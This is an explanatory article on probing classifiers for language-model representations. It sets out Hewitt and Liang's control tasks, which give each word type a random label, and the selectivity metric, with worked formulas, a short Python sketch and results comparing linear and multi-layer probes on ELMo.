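# Control tasks with random word-type labels and the selectivity of probes

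## Why a probe's accuracy is hard to interpret

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as part of speech, from the internal vectors of a neural network. They use probes to find out what a network has learned, and they usually report the probe's accuracy. That accuracy depends on both the probe and the network, and it does not show how much each contributed. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed control tasks as a check. A control task gives every word in the vocabulary one fixed random label, so that a probe can do well only by memorizing which word has which label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

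### What goes into a probe and what comes out

A language model turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers, a vector, and recomputes that vector layer by layer, mixing in information from the surrounding words. The vector a given layer computes for a word is the word's representation at that layer. The numbers result from training on a task, typically predicting the next word, so nobody decides in advance what each one stands for. Probing is one way to find out what information the vectors contain. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) counts probes among the most widely used tools for analysing neural networks.

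The standard example is part-of-speech tagging, the task of labeling every word in a text with its grammatical category. The sentence "Love is blind, and greed can blind love" has eight word tokens (occurrences of words) but only six word types (distinct word forms), because "love" and "blind" each occur twice. The first "blind" is an adjective and the second is a verb, so the word type alone does not determine the tag.

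To build a probe, a researcher runs labelled sentences through the network, records the vector that represents each token, and pairs it with the tag that a human annotator chose. The network's weights stay frozen. The probe receives one vector at a time, without the sentence, and predicts a tag. Hewitt and Liang trained theirs on 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a hand-labelled collection of English text with 45 tags.

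The simplest design is the linear probe. It computes a score for each tag as a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector *h*, then applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The prediction is softmax(*Ah* + *b*), where training sets the weights *A* and the offsets *b*. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) probe inserts one or more layers of hidden units between the vector and the scores. With one hidden layer, the prediction is softmax(*W*₂ *g*(*W*₁*h*)), where *g* replaces negative values with zero. This non-linear step lets the probe respond to combinations of features that no weighted sum can capture. The hidden layer also adds many weights. For a vector of 1,000 numbers and 45 tags, a linear probe has 45,000 weights, while an MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units has more than a million.

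Researchers score a probe by its held-out accuracy, the share of words it tags correctly in sentences it was not trained on. Many also use regularization, which makes a model less likely to fit accidental patterns in its training examples. For instance, weight decay penalizes large weights, and dropout sets a random subset of the inputs or hidden units to zero at each training step.

Researchers still routinely use probes. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes for part of speech and eleven other properties on two Pythia language models, at 19 points in training, to track when each property becomes readable. They too warn that a probe can reach high performance by memorizing word identities.

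### Two readings of a high score

In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) asks whether a probe's score of 87.8 is high or low, and compared with what. The score depends on the network and its training data, but also on the probe and the probe's own labelled data. Researchers have nonetheless treated good scores as evidence about the network alone. They have referred to the "quality" of a representation, or to the "readability" or "extractability" of the information in it, often without defining these terms.

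Hewitt and Liang ask whether high accuracy shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has "just learned the task." In the first case, the network's training has arranged the vectors so that nouns lie in one region and verbs in another, and the probe only has to find the boundary. In the second, the vectors identify each word, and the probe has learned from many labelled examples which tag usually goes with it. The knowledge of grammar then comes from the annotators who labelled those examples.

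Held-out accuracy does not rule out the second reading, because a probe can memorize the labels of individual words, and the same words appear again in the held-out sentences. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, included a baseline that assigns each word the tag it most often had in the training data. This lookup table uses no neural network, yet it tagged 89.9% of tokens correctly.

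Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, measured the same effect in bits. In their English data, the uncertainty about a token's part-of-speech tag is 3.61 bits. A classifier given only the word type leaves about 0.64 bits of uncertainty, and one given a vector from the language model BERT leaves about 0.23. Word identity alone removes more than four fifths of the uncertainty. A probe can therefore score well on part of speech by memorizing words, so a high score is weak evidence that it did anything else.

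### Why a strong enough probe can learn any task

Hewitt and Liang point out that when a representation is a lossless encoding of the sentence, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough labelled examples can learn any task. In a lossless encoding, no two sentences produce the same vectors, so some function maps the vectors back to the sentence. The correct part-of-speech tags are a function of the sentence. Composing the two functions gives a function from vectors to tags, which a sufficiently powerful probe can approximate. The same argument applies to other properties of the sentence, including those the network never had any use for.

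For example, a camera's images contain everything a classifier needs to tell cats from dogs, but no one would say that the camera has learned image classification. Hewitt makes this point in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post that accompanies the 2019 paper.

Pimentel and colleagues formalized the argument. They define the information in a representation *R* about a tag *T* as the mutual information I(*T*; *R*), the number of bits by which knowing *R* reduces the uncertainty about *T*. By the data-processing inequality, computation on data can lose information about *T* but cannot add any. The vectors are computed from the sentence *S*, so I(*T*; *S*) ≥ I(*T*; *R*). If the encoding is lossless, the sentence can also be computed from the vectors, so I(*T*; *R*) ≥ I(*T*; *S*). The two quantities are then equal, and the vectors contain exactly as much information about the tag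 as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that Hewitt and Liang's question is a false dichotomy.

In 2020 losslessness was only a plausible assumption. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues later proved a version of it for decoder-only transformers in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025). In these models, which include most current language models, each vector depends only on its own word and the words before it. Their result is that, with probability one, different input texts give different final vectors. They also compared about five billion pairs of texts in several models and found no pair with the same vector, and they recovered 100 texts of 20 tokens each, without error, from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small.

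The proof that a network preserves its input covers untrained networks as well as trained ones, so the presence of information about part of speech does not show that the network learned anything about it. Training can change how easily a probe extracts that information. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) observes that the remaining obstacle to inverting a network is computation. A linear probe trained on a few thousand labelled sentences cannot come close to reconstructing a sentence and parsing it. Losslessness therefore sets a limit on what a probe could extract, and actual probes fall short of it by an amount that varies from probe to probe and has to be measured.

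### A toy language with three parts of speech

Hewitt's post uses an invented language to illustrate the problem. Linguists have sorted its words into three parts of speech, Q, R and S. A network that never saw these labels represents each word token by one of two symbols, M or N. The symbols partly correspond to the parts of speech, but they do not separate R from S.

A small numerical example shows what a probe can do with this. The language has only two words, *a* and *b*, which are equally common. The word *a* is a Q half the time and an R the other half, while *b* is a Q half the time and an S the other half. The network outputs M for every Q and N for everything else.

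| Word | Part of speech | Network's symbol | Share of tokens | Prediction from the symbol alone | Prediction from symbol and word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | Q | M | 25% | Q | Q |
| *a* | R | N | 25% | R | R |
| *b* | Q | M | 25% | Q | Q |
| *b* | S | N | 25% | R (wrong) | S |

A probe that receives only the symbol can be at most 75% accurate, because it can predict Q for M but can only guess between R and S for N. Its errors show that the network does not distinguish R from S.

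Real representations, however, are long vectors rather than single symbols, and they very likely include the word type among the information they carry. Once the probe can also detect the word, it only needs to memorize from its training labels that N with *a* means R and N with *b* means S. Its accuracy then rises to 100%. The word alone would have given only 50%, so the probe has combined a distinction that the network did make (Q against the rest) with one that it took from the labels. Hewitt calls this the probe confounder problem. A researcher who sees only the final score would credit the network with a three-way distinction when it makes a two-way one.

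New sentences do not expose the mistake, since they consist of the same two words. Only an unfamiliar word would, because the probe has no memorized answer for it, and unfamiliar words are rare in ordinary test data. The real case is harder than the toy one because a vector of a thousand numbers mixes the symbol and the word together, whereas anyone can tell them apart in the toy input. The score does not show which of the two the probe used.

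### Random labels and untrained encoders

Two earlier lines of work had each dealt with part of this problem. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested how much a neural network can memorize by training image classifiers on random labels. On CIFAR10, a set of small images in ten classes, one network fitted 100% of the random training labels and scored 9.78% on test images, which is about chance. On ImageNet, with more than a million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. Regularization did not reliably prevent this memorization. With dropout and weight decay, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels, although weight decay stopped a different network from fitting random labels on CIFAR10.

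They also proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can reproduce any labelling of *n* examples of *d* numbers each. For 10,000 vectors of length 1,000, that is 21,000 weights, so a common MLP probe has easily enough weights to memorize labels on a large scale.

These experiments directly measure a kind of memorization that held-out accuracy already detects. Each image had its own random label, so memorizing one image's label did not help with any other image. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the result as low error on the training data and high error on the test data. A part-of-speech probe that memorizes words does not show this pattern, because its memorized answers remain useful on new text.

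Zhang and Bowman studied encoders, which are networks that turn a sentence into one vector per word. They compared encoders trained on translation, language modelling and other tasks with encoders whose weights were still random. They trained MLP probes with 1,000 hidden units on each encoder's vectors to predict part of speech, then repeated the experiment with smaller shares of the labelled sentences.

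| Labelled data for the probe | Untrained encoder, first layer | Best trained encoder | Most frequent tag per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.8 | 97.0 | 89.9 |
| 10% | 90.6 | 96.1 | 88.6 |
| 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 |

When the probe was trained on all the labelled data, an untrained encoder came within about three points of the best trained one. With 1% of the data, the gap grew to 20 points and the untrained encoder fell below the lookup table. Zhang and Bowman proposed that a probe can memorize configurations of neighbouring words along with their tags when it has plenty of labels, but not when labels are scarce. To test this, they trained classifiers to identify a nearby word from a single vector, and untrained encoders did better than every trained encoder. This is good evidence that the trained encoders' advantage in tagging reflects something about grammar, since their vectors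 revealed less about nearby words.

It does not show how much of the 97.0 accuracy comes from memorization. The apparent benefit of training is three points in the first row of the table and 20 in the last, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one row over another.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a more rigorous untrained baseline than earlier work. It compares part-of-speech probes on BERT with the same probes on 100 randomly reinitialized copies of the model. The probes on BERT did significantly better, in the statistical sense, only in the middle layers. The other layers also contain part-of-speech information, but much of it is already in the vectors that enter the network and remains after they pass through random layers.

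Such a comparison keeps the probe fixed and changes the network. It shows what training added to the representation but, as Hewitt notes in his post, gives no direct information about the probe's capacity to make decisions on its own. In 2018, researchers still lacked a measure of how much a given probe can memorize from a given representation when the memorized answers also apply to held-out text. Hewitt and Liang obtained one by drawing a random label once for each word type instead of once for each example.

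## How the random labels are assigned and selectivity is computed

To build a control task for part-of-speech tagging, a researcher lists the vocabulary *V* of all word types in the corpus. For each word type *v*, the researcher draws one of the 45 tags at random and records it as *C*(*v*), the word's control behaviour. Every token takes the label of its type regardless of context, so a sentence with the words *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ has the labels *C*(*x*₁), *C*(*x*₂), *C*(*x*₃). The researcher then trains a new probe of the same design on the same vectors, with these labels in place of the real tags. The control accuracy is the share of tokens in held-out sentences that this probe labels correctly.

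Hewitt and Liang illustrate the labelling with two short sentences. In the real tags, DT stands for determiner, NN for singular noun, VBD for past-tense verb, RB for adverb and IN for preposition, and a full stop is the tag for any sentence-ending punctuation mark.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | The | cat | ran | quickly | . |
| Real tag | DT | NN | VBD | RB | . |
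| Control label | 10 | 37 | 10 | 15 | 3 |
| Second sentence | The | dog | ran | after | ! |
| Real tag | DT | NN | VBD | IN | . |
| Control label | 10 | 15 | 10 | 42 | 42 |

"The" and "ran" occur in both sentences and have the label 10 each time. They share a label by chance. The nouns "cat" and "dog" have different labels, and "dog" has the same label as the adverb "quickly". Knowing the grammar of these sentences doesn't help predict the labels.

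Hewitt and Liang draw each word type's label from the empirical distribution of the real tags over tokens, so the 45 labels are not equally likely. If 13% of tokens are singular nouns (an illustrative figure, which the examples below reuse), each word type has a 13% chance of receiving the number that stands for singular nouns. Averaged over many draws, each label covers the same share of tokens as in the real task. A probe that ignores its input and always predicts the most common label therefore scores about the same on both tasks. The two tasks also have the same 45 outputs, so their probes have the same number of weights. Hewitt and Liang say that the exact choice of distribution is not crucial.

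*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) reused this data and reports 950,028 tokens for training, 40,117 for development and 56,684 for testing. The number of word types depends on how one treats capital letters and rare words. *Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (2016) reports 23,815 types in nearly the same training text, with upper and lower case kept distinct. This is a lower bound, because words occurring only once had first been replaced with 49 placeholder classes. As a rule of thumb, about half the word types in a text occur only once, so the full vocabulary would be around 45,000.

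The control task is therefore a lookup table with at least 23,800 random entries. A linear probe with 45,000 weights has fewer than two weights per entry, so it may well be unable to store the whole table.

### Why the labels need both structure and randomness

Hewitt and Liang require a control task to have structure, meaning that a token's word type fully determines its label, and randomness, meaning that the researcher draws each type's label independently of the others. The method fails in a different way depending on which property is missing.

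As Hewitt explains in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, no representation can have learned the control task in advance, because the labels are assigned at random and are unrelated to anything in the network's training text. If a researcher instead labeled every word type with its most frequent tag, all tokens of a word would still share one label. But a network that had learned to separate nouns from verbs would make these labels easy to predict, so high control accuracy could again come from the network.

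The draws also have to be independent, so that the label of "cat" carries no information about the label of "dog" and the probe has to learn each word separately. If a researcher instead renamed the 45 tags at random, so that all singular nouns became 7 and all adverbs became 31, a probe would learn the new labels exactly as easily as the real tags, because each label would still cover the same group of words.

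Suppose the researcher keeps the randomness but drops the structure by drawing a new label for every token. If "ran" occurs 100 times in the training sentences, each occurrence gets its own independently drawn label, and so does any occurrence in a held-out sentence. The best prediction for a held-out occurrence is then the most common label overall, whatever the word is. A large enough probe may fit the training labels perfectly, as the image classifiers of Zhang, Bengio and colleagues did, but it can do no better than chance on held-out text.

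That would make the control useless for comparing probes. Every probe that avoids overfitting would have roughly the same control accuracy, about 13% in the illustration, so subtracting it from real-task accuracy would not change the probes' ranking. Accuracy on the training labels would still differ between probes, but it measures how well a probe memorizes individual tokens, whereas a part-of-speech score benefits from memorizing words. Hewitt and Liang therefore describe their labels as having "strong non-linguistic structure", in contrast to the labels in the earlier random-label experiments, which had none.

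| How the labels are chosen | Same label for all tokens of a word | What a probe can do on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent real tag of each word | Yes | Use grammar in the vectors, or memorized words |
| Real tags renamed at random | Only if the real tag is the same | Whatever it can do on the real task |
| New random label for every token | No | Guess the commonest label |
| One independent random label per word type | Yes | Recognize familiar words and recall their labels |

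In the control task, a probe must first identify the word from its vector and then output the number assigned to that word. It can learn these random numbers only from its training labels. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe and the representation, and a probe that memorizes well from one layer may memorize poorly from another.

### Random parents for words in a sentence

Hewitt and Liang built their other control task for dependency edge prediction. In a dependency tree, every word of a sentence except one is attached to another word, its parent. In "will hold a hearing", for example, the parent of "a" is "hearing", and the parent of both "will" and "hearing" is "hold". The probe has to predict the position of each word's parent. Hewitt and Liang obtained the correct answers by converting the hand-made trees of the Penn Treebank into Stanford Dependencies, a standard scheme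 for dependency trees.

The task is simpler than full parsing. Hewitt and Liang score each link separately, so the predicted links do not have to form a tree. They also leave out the root, the one word in the sentence without a parent.

A fixed random number for each word type would not work here. The possible answers are the positions from 1 to *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens in the sentence. A word with the label 12 would have no valid answer in a sentence of eight tokens. Hewitt and Liang therefore give each word type a rule that produces a valid position in a sentence of any length, and this is why they speak of behaviours instead of labels. They draw one of three rules for each type, with equal probability:

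- Attach to self: a token at position *i* has the answer *i*.
- Attach to first: the answer is always 1.
- Attach to last: the answer is always *T*.

Their example is the 15-token sentence "The Ways and Means Committee will hold a hearing on the bill next Tuesday ." The table gives nine of the tokens, with their positions in brackets.

| Token | Real parent | Parent in the control task | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
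| The (1) | Committee (5) | The (1) | Self or first |
| Ways (2) | Committee (5) | Ways (2) | Self |
| and (3) | Ways (2) | The (1) | First |
| will (6) | hold (7) | . (15) | Last |
| hearing (9) | hold (7) | . (15) | Last |
| on (10) | hearing (9) | on (10) | Self |
| the (11) | bill (12) | . (15) | Last |
| Tuesday (14) | hold (7) | The (1) | First |
| . (15) | hold (7) | . (15) | Self or last |

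Capitalized "The" and lower-case "the" count as different word types and follow different rules. Of the three rules, "self" and "first" give the same answer for the opening word of a sentence. "Self" and "last" are practically the same rule for the full stop, because it nearly always closes its sentence.

This control task probably requires a little more than word identity. The bilinear probe scores each candidate parent with the product *h*ⱼᵀ*Ah*ᵢ, where *h*ᵢ is the word's vector, *h*ⱼ is the candidate's vector and *A* is a single weight matrix. The probe does not receive positions as numbers, so to attach a word to the last token, it has to find something in that token's vector that marks it as last. This should be fairly easy in newspaper text, since the last token is usually a punctuation mark and the first usually has a capital letter.

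With three rules instead of 45 tags, a probe also has much less to learn about each word, and its guesses are more often right. A probe that attached every token to the last position would be right about a third of the time without memorizing any words. The same selectivity score therefore has a different meaning for dependency edges than for parts of speech.

### The highest control accuracy a probe can reach

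A control task has a ceiling below 100%, because some words in the held-out sentences never occurred in the training sentences. Let *s* be the share of held-out tokens whose word type did occur in training. A perfect memorizer labels all of these correctly, and they contribute *s* × 1 to its accuracy. The remaining share, 1 − *s*, consists of unfamiliar words. Their labels are independent draws, so neither the training labels nor the vectors contain any information about them, and a probe can only guess. If *c* is the chance accuracy of the best guess, these tokens contribute (1 − *s*)*c*. The ceiling is the sum:

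ceiling = *s* + (1 − *s*)*c*

*TnT*, a paper on a statistical part-of-speech tagger, provides a realistic value of *s*. In its Penn Treebank experiments, 2.9% of test tokens were unknown words, averaged over ten random training-test splits, which gives an *s* of 0.971. Hewitt and Liang used a fixed split, for which the share may be slightly different. The table combines this *s* with several values of *c*. The value of 0.13 and the last row are illustrative.

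| Case | *s* | *c* | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 labels drawn in proportion to the real tags | 0.971 | 0.13 | 97.5% |
| 45 equally likely labels | 0.971 | 0.022 | 97.2% |
| Three rules for dependency edges | 0.971 | 0.33 | 98.1% |
| 45 labels, far fewer training sentences | 0.80 | 0.13 | 82.6% |

*c* hardly matters when nearly all held-out words appear in the training data, but *s* matters a great deal. If the probe is trained on a small sample of sentences, many held-out words will be missing from that sample, and control accuracy has to fall even if the probe has memorized every label in it. Part of any gain in selectivity then comes from the sample's smaller vocabulary. Reporting *s* next to the control accuracy lets readers see how large that part could be.

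The real task has no comparable ceiling. A probe can often tag an unfamiliar word correctly because the word's ending and neighbours give clues to its part of speech, and the vector may reflect those clues. An invented word such as "blorked" is very probably a verb form, but its control label is random.

The formula assumes that the probe recognizes every familiar word without error and remembers its label after one labelled example. Actual probes fall short of this, especially for rare words. The ceiling is also an average over draws, so a probe's accuracy on unfamiliar words may be slightly higher or lower in any one draw.

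### How common words dominate the result

Accuracy is measured over tokens, so a word that occurs a thousand times in the test sentences has a thousand times the weight of a word that occurs once. *Designing Statistical Language Learners* gives the example of an algorithm that handles 90% of word types correctly but has a token accuracy of only 20%, because the other 10% of types make up 80% of the tokens.

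In a control task, the imbalance in word frequency usually helps the probe. The most common words are the easiest to memorize because they have the most training examples, and they also affect the score most. *A Hybrid Environment for Syntax-Semantic Tagging* gives the dictionary entry for "the" from a training set of 1.1 million words of the Wall Street Journal, the newspaper whose text is used in Penn Treebank experiments. The word occurs 47,731 times, or 4.3% of all tokens, so a probe that memorizes its random label gains more than four points from that word alone.

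If *m* is the share of tokens whose type a probe has memorized and can recognize, its expected control accuracy is *m* + (1 − *m*)*c*, by the same reasoning as for the ceiling. Suppose the 100 most common word types make up half of all tokens, which is roughly right for English. A probe that has memorized only those 100 scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.13, or 56.5%, even though it has learned less than half a percent of the lookup table. A control accuracy of 56.5% therefore does not mean that a probe has memorized about half the vocabulary.

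Frequent words also make the result depend on how the labels happen to be assigned. For example, the label that each word type has a 13% chance of receiving covers 16.8% of tokens on average when "the" receives it, and 12.4% when "the" receives another label. This one random choice out of more than 20,000 changes the label's share by over four percentage points, and so changes the score of any probe that relies on guessing that label.

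The size of this effect depends on the word frequencies. If *w*ᵥ is the share of tokens that belong to word type *v*, and *p* is the probability of a label, then the share of tokens with that label has mean *p* and variance *p*(1 − *p*) × Σ*w*ᵥ² across random assignments. If 23,815 word types were all equally common, the sum of squared shares would be 1/23,815, or about 0.00004, but "the" alone contributes 0.0019. With an illustrative sum of 0.01 and *p* = 0.13, the standard deviation of the label's share is 3.4 percentage points.

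The random assignment of labels affects how hard the control task is, as well as the baseline for guessing. Words such as "a" and "the" play similar roles in sentences and may have similar vectors. A probe has to tell them apart only if they receive different labels. A probe with near-ceiling accuracy can handle either case, so the assignment hardly affects it, but a more limited probe's accuracy may rise or fall noticeably.

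For this reason, researchers should repeat the control experiment with several independent draws and report the average and the spread. Averaging five draws cuts the random variation by more than half, because the variation shrinks with the square root of the number of draws. Researchers comparing two probes should train both on the same draws, so that an easy or difficult set of labels affects both. A difference of one or two points in selectivity from a single draw is weak evidence that one probe memorizes less than the other.

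### Calculating and reading selectivity

Selectivity is the real-task accuracy minus the control accuracy, with a separate probe trained for each task. The two probes have the same design, training procedure and input vectors, but each learns its weights from its own task's labels. Selectivity is therefore a property of a probe design on a given representation, not of a single trained probe.

Hewitt and Liang applied a linear probe with default settings to the first contextual layer of the language model ELMo. On the 40,117 tokens of the development set, the probe tagged 97.2% correctly in the real task and 71.2% in the control task, so its selectivity was 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 points.

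The formula from the previous section can be used to roughly interpret the 71.2% score. With *c* = 0.13, solving *m* + (1 − *m*) × 0.13 = 0.712 gives *m* = 0.67. A probe would be expected to get about this score if it had memorized the labels for words that make up two thirds of the text and guessed on the rest. Real memorization is less clear-cut, but the score shows that even a linear probe can store many arbitrary facts about words.

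The real-task accuracy can't be divided into 71.2 points from memorization and 26.0 from the network, because memorization helps differently in the two tasks. In the real task, words with similar vectors often have the same tag, so a probe can cover many words at once, whereas in the control task it needs a separate entry for each. Zhang and Bowman's lookup table of most frequent tags reached 89.9%, well above the linear probe's control accuracy. Selectivity indicates how freely a probe can attach arbitrary labels to words, and the real-task accuracy has to be interpreted with that in mind.

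When the inputs are words in sentences and the real labels depend partly on context, high selectivity means that the probe predicts the real tags well but is much worse at assigning arbitrary labels to words. Its success on the real task is then more likely to depend on regularities already in the vectors. The highest possible selectivity for part-of-speech tagging is around 84 points, which a probe would reach if it scored 97% on the real task and only guessed on the control task.

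High selectivity is useful only when accuracy on the real task is also high. A probe with 60% accuracy on the real task and 20% on the control task has a selectivity of 40 points, more than the linear probe above, but it is a poor tagger. Hewitt and Liang therefore look for probes with both high accuracy and high selectivity.

A value near zero means that the probe can learn random labels about as well as real ones. Its accuracy on the real task then gives no reason to prefer one reading of a high score to the other. With the control-task ceiling at about 97.5%, a probe that memorized perfectly and scored 97.2% on the real task would have a selectivity of −0.3, however much the network had learned about grammar. A low value is therefore a reason to distrust the probe, but it is not evidence that the representation lacks the property. Multi-layer probes with default settings have selectivity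 much closer to zero than the linear probe does.

Selectivity is negative when the random labels are easier to predict than the real ones. Voita and Titov report such a case for the lowest layer of ELMo, which computes each word's vector from its letters alone. An MLP probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on the real task and 96.3% on the control task, for a selectivity of −2.6.

This is because every token of a word has the same vector in this layer, so the probe cannot distinguish the noun "love" from the verb and must get some of the real tags wrong. *A Hybrid Environment for Syntax-Semantic Tagging* reports that 36.4% of the words in its Wall Street Journal text could take more than one tag. In the control task, each word has the same random label everywhere, so no word is ambiguous. A vector that identifies only the word is ideal for this task, and the probe came within about a point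 of the estimated ceiling.

### A procedure for measuring selectivity

Hewitt and Liang released their code and data on CodaLab, a platform for reproducible experiments, and on GitHub. Voita and Titov built on that code and released an extended version. There is also a separate implementation of the tagging control task in NeuroX, a Python library for analysing the neurons of language models. Its function goes through the training, development and test sentences in turn, draws a label whenever it meets a new word type, and stores the label for later occurrences. In outline, the labelling takes only a few lines of Python:

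```python
rng = numpy.random.default_rng(seed)
C = {}                                   # one dictionary for all splits
for word in train_words + dev_words + test_words:
    if word not in C:
        C[word] = rng.choice(tags, p=tag_shares)

control_train = [C[word] for word in train_words]
control_dev   = [C[word] for word in dev_words]
control_test  = [C[word] for word in test_words]
```

The complete measurement for a tagging task has eight steps.

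1. Divide the labelled sentences into training, development and test sets. Run them all through the frozen network and store the vector of each token at the chosen layer.
2. Decide what counts as a word type. NeuroX distinguishes upper and lower case by default, which matches Hewitt and Liang's example, and offers a setting that ignores case.
3. Count how often each real tag occurs in the training set, and divide by the number of tokens to get the probabilities for the draw. NeuroX also allows equal probabilities.
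4. Draw one label for each word type and apply it to all three sets. A separate dictionary for each set would be a serious error. The same word would then have unrelated labels in training and testing, control accuracy would fall to chance, and selectivity would look far higher than it is.
5. Train the probe on the real tags. Hewitt and Liang use the Adam optimizer, halve the learning rate after each pass through the data that fails to reach a new lowest loss on the development set, and stop after four such passes in a row.
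6. Train a new probe on the control labels, with the same architecture, regularization and stopping rule. The stopping rule now uses the control labels of the development set.
7. Measure both accuracies on held-out sentences and subtract. Hewitt and Liang report results on the development set. Voita and Titov prefer the test set, because the development set has already helped to decide when training stops.
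8. Repeat steps 4, 6 and 7 with new random seeds, for instance five times. Report the real-task accuracy, the mean and spread of the control accuracy, the resulting selectivity, and the share *s* of test tokens whose word type occurred in training.

For dependency edges, the program skips step 3, and in step 4 it draws one of the three attachment rules for each word type with equal probability. It then converts the rule into a position separately for each token, because the result depends on the token's place in the sentence and the sentence's length.

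## Linear, bilinear and multi-layer probes compared

By 2019, researchers disagreed about how complex a probe should be. The earliest probing studies used linear probes, but multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) had since become at least as popular. Supporters of simple probes wanted to find information that is easily accessible in a representation. Supporters of MLPs replied that a network may encode useful properties non-linearly, and that both kinds of probe tend to show similar trends. Hewitt and Liang used selectivity to compare the two kinds of probe. In his dissertation, *Understanding Language Models Through Discovery and by Design*, Hewitt (2024) recalls that he wanted clear evidence that multi-layer probes could mislead researchers.

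### Six probes with default settings

Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on 1,024-dimensional vectors from ELMo1, the first contextual layer of an ELMo model trained on 5.5 billion words. They chose this layer because earlier work had found it the most useful across many tasks, including part of speech and syntax. The accuracies below are for the Penn Treebank's development set. By default, each hidden layer has 1,000 units, there is no dropout or weight decay, and training runs for at most 100,000 steps, or about 40 passes through the data.

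| Task | Probe | Prediction | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | softmax(*Ah*ᵢ + *b*) | 46,000 |
| Part of speech | MLP-1 | softmax(*W*₂ *g*(*W*₁*h*ᵢ)) | 1.07 million |
| Part of speech | MLP-2 | softmax(*W*₃ *g*(*W*₂ *g*(*W*₁*h*ᵢ))) | 2.07 million |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | softmax over *j* of *h*ⱼᵀ*Ah*ᵢ + *b* | 1.05 million |
| Dependency edges | MLP-1 | softmax over *j* of *W*₂ *g*(*W*₁[*h*ⱼ; *h*ᵢ]) | 2.05 million |
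| Dependency edges | MLP-2 | softmax over *j* of *W*₃ *g*(*W*₂ *g*(*W*₁[*h*ⱼ; *h*ᵢ])) | 3.05 million |

As before, *h*ᵢ is the word's vector and *g* replaces negative values with zero. The probe's input, [*h*ⱼ; *h*ᵢ], is the candidate parent's vector followed by the word's own vector, 2,048 numbers in all. A dependency probe computes one score for each candidate *j*, and the softmax runs over all the candidates in the sentence.

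The weight counts come from the matrix sizes and exclude bias terms. The MLP-1 probe for tagging has 23 times as many weights as the linear probe, and a second hidden layer adds another million. For each entry in the control task's lookup table, MLP-1 has up to 45 weights and MLP-2 has up to 87, compared with about two for the linear probe.

The bilinear probe counts as simple even though it has about as many weights as the tagging MLP-1. It has no hidden units, and if one of the two vectors stays fixed, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the other. Its matrix is large because it holds one weight for every pairing of a number in *h*ⱼ with a number in *h*ᵢ.

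### Nearly equal tagging accuracy, very different control accuracy

| Task | Probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP-1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP-2 | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | MLP-1 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
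| Dependency edges | MLP-2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

Two of these figures differ between the text and the results table in Hewitt and Liang's paper. The text gives a default selectivity of 16.7 for the bilinear probe and 1.3 for the dependency MLP-2. The table lists those values for probes trained with dropout, and gives default values of 6.6 and 1.9. Hewitt's dissertation repeats the error.

MLP-1 beat the linear probe by 0.1 points in part-of-speech tagging (about 40 of the 40,117 development tokens) and by 21.6 points in the control task (about 8,700 tokens). By the formula from the previous section, MLP-1's control accuracy corresponds to memorizing the labels of words that make up 92% of the text, compared with 67% for the linear probe.

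The gain of 0.1 points has at least three possible explanations. The vectors may contain some part-of-speech information that only a non-linear probe can read. MLP-1 may have memorized the usual tags of a few dozen words that the linear probe gets wrong, and its control accuracy shows that it has far more than enough capacity to do so. The gain may also be due to chance, since an accuracy of 97.2% on 40,117 tokens has a sampling error of about 0.08 points. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* says that the slight gain "may not faithfully reflect properties of the representation."

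The control result does not prove that MLP-1 relied on memorized words when it predicted real tags, and the linear probe also memorizes a good deal. Hewitt's later view is that simple probes don't have this problem compared with complex ones. The case for the linear probe is that it reaches nearly the same tagging accuracy with much less capacity to memorize.

MLP-2 has nearly twice as many weights as MLP-1, but its control accuracy is only 0.4 points higher. MLP-1 is already within about five points of the estimated ceiling of 97.5%. The remaining gap is probably mostly due to rare words, for which a probe has few examples to learn from, however many weights it has.

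### Why the dependency results are harder to judge

In dependency edge prediction, MLP-1 beat the bilinear probe by 3.3 points and MLP-2 beat it by 4.9. Hewitt and Liang report a second set of results for the same probes on ELMo1, probably from another training run, in which the bilinear probe scores 89.7 and MLP-1 scores 92.5. The two sets differ by at most 0.7 points, so the gains are too large to be due to chance.

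Control accuracy also rose, by 10.6 points for MLP-1 and 9.6 for MLP-2, so memorization could account for part of the improvement. Memorization is less useful here than in tagging, though, because a probe that has memorized that "the" usually attaches to a noun soon after it still has to find that noun in each new sentence. The control task tests whether a probe can memorize one of three rules for each word, but not whether it can memorize which pairs of words tend to go together, which would be more useful for finding real parents.

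MLP-2 scored 1.6 points higher than MLP-1 on real parents but 1.0 point lower on the random rules. Memorization of single words does not explain the improvement, because it should have raised both scores.

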